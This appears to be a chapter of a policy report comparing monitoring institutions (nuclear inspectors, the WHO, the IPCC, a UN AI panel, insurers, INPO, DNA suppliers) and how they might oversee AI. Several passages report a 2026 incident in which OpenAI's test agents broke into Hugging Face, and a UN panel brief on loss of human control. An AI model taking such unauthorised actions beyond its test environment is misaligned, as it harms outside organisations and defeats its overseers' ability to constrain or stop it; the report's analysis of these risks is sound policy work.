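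With these invented figures, reporting would become the cheaper choice only if the fine exceeded $450 million or outsiders exposed more than 98 per cent of concealed incidents. Many companies report for other reasons, including conscience and fear of losing their staff's trust. But small fines barely change the calculation, and New York's are not much larger. Matias and Zhang also think that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they propose infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

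The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, recommends extending reporting to near misses and finding ways to encourage early and candid reports, according to Hoefer. One way is to limit how others can use a report against the company that files it. Companies are already preparing to protect themselves. The National Law Review article advises them to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege, which lets them withhold some documents from a court. A regulator may then receive a short, careful account of an incident while the lawyer keeps the fuller one.

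Aviation treats people who report their mistakes more leniently. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and close calls from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. Pilots have less reason to fear NASA because it cannot punish them. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as one of the main decisions in designing an incident reporting system. In California, OES may share reports with other state agencies, and the Attorney General, who seeks the penalties, can also see them.

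One objection is that protecting developers that file reports would shield negligence. A developer could ignore an alert, let its agents break into a hospital, file a report and then tell the hospital's lawyers that the matter was closed. Companies might also report every doubtful decision just to gain protection. The aviation scheme guards against this by excluding crimes, accidents and deliberate violations. That line would be harder to draw for AI companies, because a decision to keep a test running can be deliberate without being malicious.

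A 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure offers narrower protection. Plaintiffs cannot use a company's report in court, or documents created solely to prepare it, but they can still demand the original logs and emails and question the staff. A similar rule for AI would let a developer explain its mistake to the government without giving plaintiffs a written admission to use in court, while a hospital harmed by the mistake could still prove negligence from the ordinary records. The hospital would first have to know about the incident, so the protection should depend on the developer also telling the victims.

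The case for full immunity is strongest for near misses. Nobody has suffered damage, so immunity deprives no one of compensation, and reporting a near miss may reveal a fault in time to repair it.

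## International inspectorates and scientific panels

A national regulator cannot inspect laboratories in another country, and foreign governments have little reason to trust its reports about laboratories at home. International bodies exist partly to solve this problem, because governments that distrust one another may still accept evidence from an organisation they all belong to. Nuclear inspectors, a sensor network that detects nuclear tests, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN's climate panel have operated for decades, so there is a record to judge them by, but the UN's panel on AI is much newer.

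| Body | What information comes in | Who interprets it | Where its authority ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Governments' declarations of nuclear material; inspections, cameras, samples, satellite images | Its staff; a board of 35 countries judges compliance | It can report a country to the Security Council but cannot force its way in |
| Nuclear test-ban organisation | Readings from more than 300 stations | Its staff analyse the signals; each government decides whether it was a nuclear test | No on-site inspections until the treaty is in force |
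| WHO | Governments' notifications; news and other unofficial reports | Its staff and an emergency committee; the director-general decides | It can declare an emergency and give advice, but no orders |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Published research | Volunteer scientists; governments approve the summaries | It reports but does not prescribe policy |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Published research and company disclosures | 40 appointed experts | It reports but has no right to enter a laboratory |

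### Nuclear inspections

The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting uranium or plutonium from civilian plants into bombs. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, these countries declare their nuclear material and describe the plants that hold it. Inspectors compare the records with what they find, seal stored material and install cameras.

Much of this is bookkeeping. Inspectors take a plant's opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with the closing stock. The agency regards 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a bomb. A loss of that size would be obvious at a small research reactor. But a large reprocessing plant may separate 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and a 1 per cent measurement error would be 80 kilograms, enough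 for ten bombs. Seals and cameras matter more in such a plant because bookkeeping alone cannot show whether a bomb's worth of plutonium is missing.

Bookkeeping also cannot reveal an undeclared plant. Iraq had joined the treaty, and in the 1980s inspectors visited its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year without finding a violation. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium in other buildings, some on the same site. The inspectors learned of this only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them the right to go almost anywhere in the country. That June, a team using American intelligence photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away from a base near Fallujah, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

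The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement now in force in more than 140 countries. Governments that accept it must also declare uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and related research. Inspectors can visit undeclared places, often with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic particles that show whether anybody has enriched uranium there. This makes hiding a programme much harder, but the protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

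Better detection did not stop North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded from samples that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection, and in 1993 the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to cooperate. The country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director-general, said in September 2026 that the weapons programme was continuing in violation of Security Council resolutions, according to *AIEA estima que capacidade de energia nuclear pode mais que triplicar* (2026).

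### Locked out of Iran

Iran is the most important current test. The agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, and the next day Israel began a 12-day war that the United States joined. Both countries attacked Iranian nuclear sites again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in June and September 2026 but have had no access to the other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

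Before the first attack, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. This contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) stresses that the estimate is old, and that the agency's failure to verify the stock is not evidence that Iran has diverted it. The agency also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment facility at Isfahan. Iran declared the facility on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the war began.

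On 18 November 2026 Grossi said that the agency could not confirm that Iran's nuclear activities were peaceful. Three days earlier, an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said that inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until the war permanently ended and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. In October Grossi had reported no sign of attempts to repair or rebuild the sites. Satellite images can support that kind of report, but they cannot show how much uranium is in a container.

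The agency is still useful because it says plainly what it does not know. But the case shows how quickly inspectors can lose access when a government thinks inspections endanger it. Iranian officials accused the agency of helping to justify the 2025 attack. Whether or not the accusation is fair, a government has a reason to keep inspectors out if it expects its enemies to use the inspectors' findings to choose targets.

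### Detecting nuclear tests

The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization runs a network of stations that measure vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Stations in South Korea or Japan can record tremors from North Korea without its government's permission. The commission's staff in Vienna compare arrival times at different stations to locate an event, then examine its depth and wave pattern to judge whether it was an earthquake or an explosion.

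The network has detected all six North Korean tests. More than 20 stations recorded the first one, in October 2006, although its yield was below that of a thousand tonnes of TNT. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon. The gas matters because analysts cannot distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size by seismic waves alone. After the 2009 test, the network found no such gas, so the conclusion that the explosion was nuclear rested on its size and on North Korea's announcement.

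The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which created an international system for detecting nuclear tests, is not in force. It opened for signature in 1996, but 44 named countries must ratify it first. Eight of them, including the United States and China, have not done so, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. Until the treaty enters into force, no country can demand an on-site inspection. Even then, at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council would have to approve each one.

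Such inspections would matter most for small explosions. In February 2026 the American government accused China of carrying out a secret test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. The network had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but they were too weak to determine their cause from the data. Inspectors on the ground might have been able to determine it.

### The WHO and the week before the emergency

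Until 2005 the International Health Regulations required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and the WHO officially relied on government reports. China's concealment of the SARS outbreak in 2002 and 2003 persuaded countries to change the rules. A government must now notify the WHO of any potential international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO can also use unofficial reports, including those from volunteer networks, and ask the government to verify them. If the government refuses to cooperate, the WHO may share the information with other countries.

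This power helped at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019 WHO staff found a notice from Wuhan's health authority about unexplained pneumonia, and the next day WHO asked China for information. China replied on 3 January 2020 and confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but could not agree on whether COVID-19 was an international emergency. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the director-general, declared one on 30 January, after the committee had met again. Over that week, confirmed cases worldwide rose from 581 to 7,818, partly because testing was catching up. An independent panel set up at the request of the WHO's members concluded in 2021 that he could have declared the emergency by 22 January. It also found that many governments did little in February, after the declaration. The week's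 delay was a mistake, but the governments' inaction probably did more harm.

One reason for the delay was that the committee could only say yes or no, and some members wanted an intermediate level of alert. Another was that the WHO depended on China's cooperation, since its investigators cannot enter a country without an invitation. The WHO praised China in public, but recordings of internal meetings, which the Associated Press reported in June 2020, show officials complaining that China was withholding data. If the WHO had criticized China openly, it might have lost the little information it was getting.

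Countries also have reason to fear reporting outbreaks honestly to the WHO. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other governments banned flights from southern Africa, against the WHO's advice. The International Health Regulations require governments to justify such bans, but the WHO cannot overturn them.

Amendments that took effect in September 2025 added a "pandemic emergency" alert above the existing one, but not the earlier, lower alert that the committee had wanted in January 2020. The United States rejected the amendments and left the WHO in January 2026. It had supplied about a sixth of the organization's income, and the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. American laboratories can still share data if their government allows it, but other countries can no longer rely on getting it. The US Centers for Disease Control and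 Prevention had been among the few laboratories that help the WHO choose the strains for flu vaccines.

### How the climate panel earns trust slowly

Scientific panels do not need access to secret sites because they assess published research. The IPCC, created in 1988, has 195 member governments. For its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors assessed more than 14,000 publications and answered about 78,000 review comments. They used standard terms to express how likely their findings were, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90 per cent.

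Scientists write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but government delegates must approve each summary line by line, by consensus. The scientists can refuse wording that contradicts the science. Oil exporters and low-lying island states therefore accept the same text, and a government that has approved it cannot easily dismiss it later. This process produces cautious text and is slow. The last full round of reports took from 2015 to 2023. A report on AI that took as long and was finished today would have begun in 2018, before OpenAI released GPT-2, and would have needed rewriting several times.

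### The UN's panel on AI

The UN designed its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to work faster. The General Assembly set up the panel in August 2025 and approved its 40 members, recommended by the Secretary-General, in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States voting against. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. Members serve in a personal capacity, and their findings need no UN approval, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Governments therefore have less opportunity to weaken the text than at the IPCC, but also less reason to defend it.

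The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), published in July, describes the panel's mandate as policy-relevant but not prescriptive. At its launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments they could no longer say they "did not know" (UN News, 2026).

On 21 September, two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the panel published its first brief on a specific event. The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, named three conditions for loss of control: a goal that conflicts with human intentions, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. The panel found that all three had been present that summer, and that stopping the agents this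 time did not prove that people could control more capable ones. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and other research. The panel did not investigate the companies itself. METR had been unable to examine OpenAI's own response, so the panel was no better able to explain why staff had let the test continue in June. The panel can bring expertise from many countries to the published evidence, but companies still decide what evidence to release.

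In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the brief treats the company's failure as a problem with the model. They argue that the agents behaved as one would expect of a system with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules. They would rather hold the company legally liable, which does not require accepting a disputed theory about catastrophe. They also warn against reading the agents' notes as evidence of humanlike intentions.

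The critics' point about responsibility is important, and the panel partly concedes it by saying that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. But a court can make OpenAI pay for the break-in without learning whether a more capable model would break out of a better test environment, so research into the model is still needed. That question remains even if the critics are right to doubt the agents' notes, because the agents took the unauthorised actions whatever the notes mean.

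The UN panel will probably be more useful for comparing incidents than for investigating individual ones. It says that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. Its findings will go to a UN conference on AI governance in New York in May 2027, according to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*.

### Why governments accept detection more readily than enforcement

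Countries have paid for a worldwide network to detect violations of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, even though some of them will not ratify it. Governments can use the network to learn what their rivals are doing and still decide for themselves how to respond. A government can condemn an enemy's test, say little about an ally's and keep the option of testing its own weapons. Automatic penalties would take away that freedom. On-site inspections are less acceptable to governments than remote detection, because foreign inspectors may see unrelated secrets, but more acceptable than automatic penalties. From 2001 the United States kept paying for the sensors but stopped paying for inspection preparations.

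Detection does little to deter cheating if punishment is unlikely. Suppose the penalty is ten times what a government hopes to gain by cheating. If other countries catch 95 per cent of offenders but punish only one in 20 of those they catch, the expected penalty is 0.95 × 0.05 × 10, or slightly less than half the gain. Perfect detection would raise it only to half, whereas punishing one in nine of those caught would raise it above the gain. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a penalty, so a government allied with one of them may expect to escape punishment.

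Still, information has some value even when no penalty follows. It lets neighbouring countries prepare. Inspection can also show that a government accused of cheating has done nothing wrong, and it is more useful for that purpose than a court.

A body that depends on its members' consent can lose information when that information is most needed. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site, several Russian stations in the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring network stopped sending radiation data. Russia replied that sharing the data was voluntary. In 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. Its agreement with the agency allowed this, so the agency could protest but could not send them anyway.

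Members also have a less visible influence through funding. Compulsory dues cover less than a quarter of the WHO's budget, and most of the rest comes from voluntary contributions, which donors usually earmark for particular purposes. A director-general who offends a large donor may have to dismiss staff working on a disease that interested the donor. Higher compulsory dues would reduce this risk, though a country can still leave, as the United States has done. A reserve fund large enough to replace the biggest contributor's payments for two or three years would give the other members time to adjust.

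### Proposals for an international AI inspectorate

In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) argues that the UN concerns itself with the effects of AI but has no presence where companies build it. No multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. He cites a 2026 episode in which the White House suspended Anthropic's most capable model under export controls and then approved it for about a hundred American institutions. People in other countries had no say. He wants a UN body modelled on the IAEA to give every country the kind of assurance that British and American testers give their own governments.

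Norway and Finland began a diplomatic effort with a similar aim in September 2026. Their declaration asks companies to accept independent evaluation and compulsory testing before release, and asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring countries together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

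The declaration does not call for slower development. It had 22 signatories at first, including Germany and Spain but not the United States, China, Britain, France or Italy, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026). By November, 32 countries and the European Commission had signed, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, prefers a UN body but is willing to leave the form open so that nobody rejects it merely for belonging to the UN. Støre is also looking to the G7 and G20, two smaller groups of large economies, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

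On 23 November Guterres gave countries a year to develop a common framework for AI risks, with independent tests of advanced models and cross-border incident reports. The framework would not be a treaty, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall during his successor's term.

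### What nuclear inspection can teach AI inspectors

Counting scarce equipment is the feature that carries over best. Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of specialised chips. Few companies can make these chips, and the data centres that house them use enough electricity to be hard to hide. Governments could declare their chips as they declare uranium, and inspectors could check a sample. If 1,000 of 100,000 declared chips had disappeared, an inspector who tried to locate 300 of the declared chips, chosen at random, would have a 95 per cent chance of discovering that at least one was missing.

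Tracking AI chips would show where they were but not how they were used. Uranium enriched to 90 per cent has few civilian uses, while the same chips can train a dangerous model, forecast the weather or answer customers' questions. An AI inspectorate would therefore need records of how companies used their chips and a way to check that nobody had altered those records, which is technically harder than checking the seal on a container of uranium.

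Bookkeeping works even less well for the finished model. An inspector can detect the theft of 8 kilograms of plutonium because the store then holds 8 kilograms less, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counts files will find nothing missing. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an AI version of the IAEA is unlikely because the spread of the technology is hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). He is right about models that anyone can download, but his objection is weaker before and during training, because the chips have to be kept in a physical location.

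Inspectors also need to know how much material or computing power is dangerous. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little, but better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. If that requirement fell by two-thirds every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train could be matched three years later with about 4 × 10²⁴, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would miss the newer model. The inspectorate would have to keep revising its limits, and some members could object each time.

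Testing the models themselves would help, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that nobody can yet specify and bound the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail, as nuclear safety analysts can for a plant. Nuclear inspectors look mainly for diverted material and undeclared plants, while AI inspectors might have to look for kinds of behaviour that nobody has seen before. A clean result from an AI inspection would therefore be weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

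The greatest political difference between nuclear and AI inspections is whom the inspectors would watch. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries, including the United States and China, keep their nuclear weapons, and inspectors see only the civilian facilities that those five choose to offer. The United States and China also lead in AI, so an AI inspectorate that exempted them would miss most of the work it was meant to monitor. The UN's AI panel covers only non-military uses, and the summit in Barbados where Guterres set his deadline also excluded military uses. The IAEA can leave weapons programmes out of its work in most countries because those countries have promised not to have any, but no government has made such a promise about military AI.

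Rivals have sometimes inspected each other instead of relying on a neutral body. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty that let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile sites. Inspectors lived outside one missile factory in each country and checked large loads as they left, so they could detect a banned missile without learning everything about how the factory worked. A similar arrangement for AI might let each side confirm how many chips a data centre held and whether they were running one large training job, without revealing the model's weights. The two countries would have to want this, and so far they have agreed only on a channel for discussing AI incidents.

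Smaller countries can also press for inspections as customers. President Emmanuel Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security to enter markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants an off switch as a condition of purchase. Barbados alone can't impose terms on a company like OpenAI, but the European Union might, and trade restrictions helped make the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer effective. Setting conditions for buyers' markets would be a better place to start than a world inspectorate with no right to enter the two countries that matter most. These conditions would not cover models that companies use only internally, like the prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in, unless buyers also demanded evidence about those.

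### A panel for all catastrophic risks

Another proposal is a panel that would apply the IPCC's method to every danger that could ruin civilisation. It would help fill the gap in foresight and coordination that Rhodes and Kemp found. Experts could compare pandemics, volcanoes and AI on the same scale and study how one disaster might set off another. They could also report disagreements and unlikely but terrible outcomes, which a search for consensus tends to remove. To save time, the panel could approve a recommendation once 90 per cent of governments endorsed it, so that one objector could not block it.

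Following the model of climate science also has political dangers. Voters who resent international experts may reject a warning because of who issued it, and governments may treat a report as a substitute for action. A similar panel on biodiversity, created in 2012, has caused little controversy, but this is weak evidence that an AI panel would avoid these problems. Biodiversity decides few elections, while a recommendation to halt the training of AI models would threaten enormous investments.

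The panel's more basic limit is that it would rely on published work. It could identify which dangers should be monitored, but it would seldom learn that a particular laboratory was about to cause a disaster. Very large volcanic eruptions would probably be its best subject, because most of the evidence is public and the international arrangements for them are weak.

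## Insurers and industry associations

Governments have to agree before an international panel or inspectorate can exist. A market might supply monitors without their agreement, because whoever has to pay for a loss gains by watching for it. People who distrust the state as a monitor need something like this to be true. Borders, for instance, wants people of ordinary morality to check up on one another, but he doesn't say who would pay for it. Insurers have the clearest reason to pay, and companies that share a reputation or a legal liability have a weaker one.

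### What an insurer gains by watching

Few people will pay for a published warning, because it is a public good, but an insurer keeps the savings from its own inspections. Suppose an insurer covers a factory for $10 million, and a yearly inspection would cut the factory's annual chance of burning down from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The inspection would save the insurer $50,000 a year on average, so if it costs $5,000, the insurer will carry it out even if no law requires it.

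Insurance also creates what economists call moral hazard, because a building owner who is insured against fire has less reason to replace old wiring. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts more than offset this effect, as Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* An insurer can make the owner bear part of the loss, charge careless owners more, inspect the building, or refuse to pay an owner who broke the conditions. Some insurers have also paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter laws.

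Insurers can sometimes stop an activity by refusing to cover it. In 2012, American and European sanctions cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require this insurance, so the ships could not unload and Iran's exports fell sharply, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. But the insurers could stop the ships only because the ports required insurance, and they refused cover because governments told them to.

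### Why the incentive falls short for catastrophes

When the possible loss is much larger than the policy, an insurer gains much less from monitoring than society does. Suppose that monitoring cuts the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar loss from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. That monitoring is worth $5 billion a year to society. An insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million gains only $2.5 million a year, so it might pay for just a few inspectors.

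| Who bears the loss | Most they can lose | Value to them of halving the risk, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $1 trillion | $5 billion |
| A developer worth $200 billion | $200 billion | $1 billion |
| An insurer with a $500 million limit | $500 million | $2.5 million |
| A start-up worth $100 million | $100 million | $500,000 |

A company that would go bankrupt in a disaster also takes too little care, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. If the monitoring cost $2 billion a year, the developer in the table would refuse to pay for it, although society would gain more than twice the cost. Even the $1 billion figure depends on a court tracing the damage to the company and making it pay.

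Trout gives other reasons for carelessness, including competition for customers, rivals' ability to copy safety research, founders' overconfidence, and the expectation that the government would rescue an important company.

Insurers also avoid losses that arrive together. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $25 million, each with a 1 per cent chance of a claim in any year. It expects ten claims a year, or $250 million. If the claims are independent, a reserve of $500 million will be enough in all but one or two years in a thousand. If every customer uses the same AI model and claims arise only from a fault that affects them all, the insurer will pay nothing in most years but owe $25 billion about once a century. Its average annual loss is the same, but the $25 billion in claims would bankrupt it.

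So insurers have good reason to watch for accidents that are frequent, limited in size and unrelated to one another. This also helps somewhat against catastrophes, because a small accident can reveal the fault that would cause a large one. An insurer liable for the break-in at Hugging Face would have wanted to know in May why OpenAI's agents could reach the internet. But it would have stopped paying for the investigation once the investigation cost more than the claims it was likely to prevent.

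### Boiler inspections

In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,100 people. The next year a group of Connecticut businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. They thought that regular inspection could prevent most boiler explosions, which many people regarded as unavoidable. The company sold inspection and insurance together, and for much of its history it spent more on inspecting boilers than on paying claims.

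Boilers suited this method well. An explosion in one mill did not cause an explosion in the next, so the insurer could spread the risk. Explosions were common enough for engineers to learn the causes, and the insurer could afford the damage. The owner's own building usually stood next to the boiler, so he had a reason to let the inspector in.

Insurers developed the method of boiler inspection, and legislation extended it to owners who would not have paid for it. Connecticut had passed a boiler inspection law in 1864, but elsewhere private inspectors reached only the owners who chose to buy insurance. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state passed a law in 1907 that led to compulsory rules for boilers, and a national engineering code followed within a decade. Many states then let insurers' licensed inspectors carry out the required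 inspections.

### The nuclear industry's private inspectorate

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the American companies that operated nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team made up of its own staff and engineers from other companies. The team spends around two weeks there, watches people work and grades the plant.

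The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) relies heavily on embarrassment. Chief executives learn their plants' grades at a meeting of their peers, so the head of a badly run plant has to sit among colleagues who know how it scored. Those colleagues have reason to care, because an accident at that plant could turn the public against their own plants too.

The companies could also lose money. The insurer they jointly own requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, makes the companies share the cost of a serious accident. Ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million and the industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). That second layer comes to nearly $140 million for each of about 95 reactors, wherever the accident happens. The paper describes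 the government as the third layer, but the companies' liability ends with the second, and Congress would decide what else to do for the victims.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs these arrangements with its power to shut plants down. INPO's criticism of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had little effect for years, until the NRC closed the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment of its management, and the two top executives left.

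The industry's record did improve. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than two a decade later. INPO deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its own rules over the same period. Both missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

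The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its grades and evaluations secret because, it argues, plant staff would otherwise be less candid. A campaign group sued for the release of reports that INPO had voluntarily given to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could withhold them. The argument for secrecy is reasonable, but secrecy also prevents people who live near a plant from learning what the best-informed inspectors think of it.

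Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) attributes the success of nuclear self-regulation to peer pressure, the companies' shared dependence on public trust and the constant threat of government action, and suggests encouraging the same conditions in AI. The lack of competition for customers among nuclear operators would be hard to reproduce. Most operators in 1979 were regional monopolies, so a company lost nothing by telling the others how to run a reactor, whereas AI developers that shared what they had learned would be helping their rivals.

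### DNA suppliers

Companies that make DNA to order check many of their orders, although American law does not generally require it. In 2006 journalists at *The Guardian* showed how weak the checks were by buying a short piece of smallpox DNA by post. In 2009 five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences, verify customers' identities and have people review doubtful cases. The consortium has estimated that its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

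Export controls and American rules on dangerous pathogens give DNA suppliers a legal reason to know what they are making. Suppliers also share a reputation, so one attack with purchased DNA would probably bring harsh regulation for all of them. But a supplier that never checks its orders saves the reviewers' wages, and it is not liable for the damage if another supplier's customer releases a virus.

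Firms outside the consortium are therefore the main weakness, because a customer refused by one company can try another. Members' checks may also be inadequate if nobody tests them. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers as a test, and 36 shipped them.

In 2024 the American government issued a framework that would require researchers with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that declared that they screened orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Such a rule sends business to careful suppliers, but it doesn't apply to buyers without federal grants.

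### Insurers retreat from AI

Most business insurance policies were written before generative AI became common and neither mention nor exclude it. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of the AI risks insurers cover are "silent" in this way, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers have carried these risks without pricing them or checking how customers use AI.

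Many insurers now want the option to exclude AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, the broadest of them removes cover for injury, property damage and harm such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley went further and proposed to exclude claims involving any "actual or alleged use" of AI. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CSIS cites a report that state officials had approved more than 80 per cent of the requests.

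Few insurers have put the exclusions into use, so the retreat so far is smaller than the filings suggest. AIG says it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers it will advise clients to go elsewhere if an insurer excludes AI. This may preserve cover for companies that use AI, but it could also cause insurers that ask hard questions to lose business to those that don't.

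Insurers hesitate to cover AI partly because they know too little about what they would be covering. In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, judged generative AI by nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. Generative AI failed three outright, including the requirements that the largest possible loss be limited and that the insurer be able to learn what the customer knows. Past losses vary too widely to provide much guidance. An Air Canada chatbot's false statement cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Developers restrict access to some of their most capable models, so insurers may be unable to examine the systems that worry them most.

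### Policies that come with a test

A few insurers examine an AI system before they insure it. Munich Re, the German company that now owns Hartford Steam Boiler, has sold AI cover since 2018. It agrees on a target with the customer, such as a maximum error rate, and pays if the system does worse. Before setting the price, underwriters often run simulations to estimate how likely errors are. The Hindustan Times article calls this a de facto audit. The insurer Beazley asks customers structured questions about how they govern their AI.

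These policies show that insurers will monitor AI when they can measure the risk. But a mortgage-screening tool's error rate is little help in judging whether an agent might break into another company. The policies' limits are also small, at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in 2025. If that policy covered the trillion-dollar loss in the earlier example, halving the chance of the loss would save its insurers $1.5 million a year. METR received free model access worth more than a quarter of that saving for one investigation at OpenAI.

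George Lewin-Smith, head of the AI insurer Testudo, told the newspaper that the large developers are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but nobody offers it. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

### Pricing risk without reducing it

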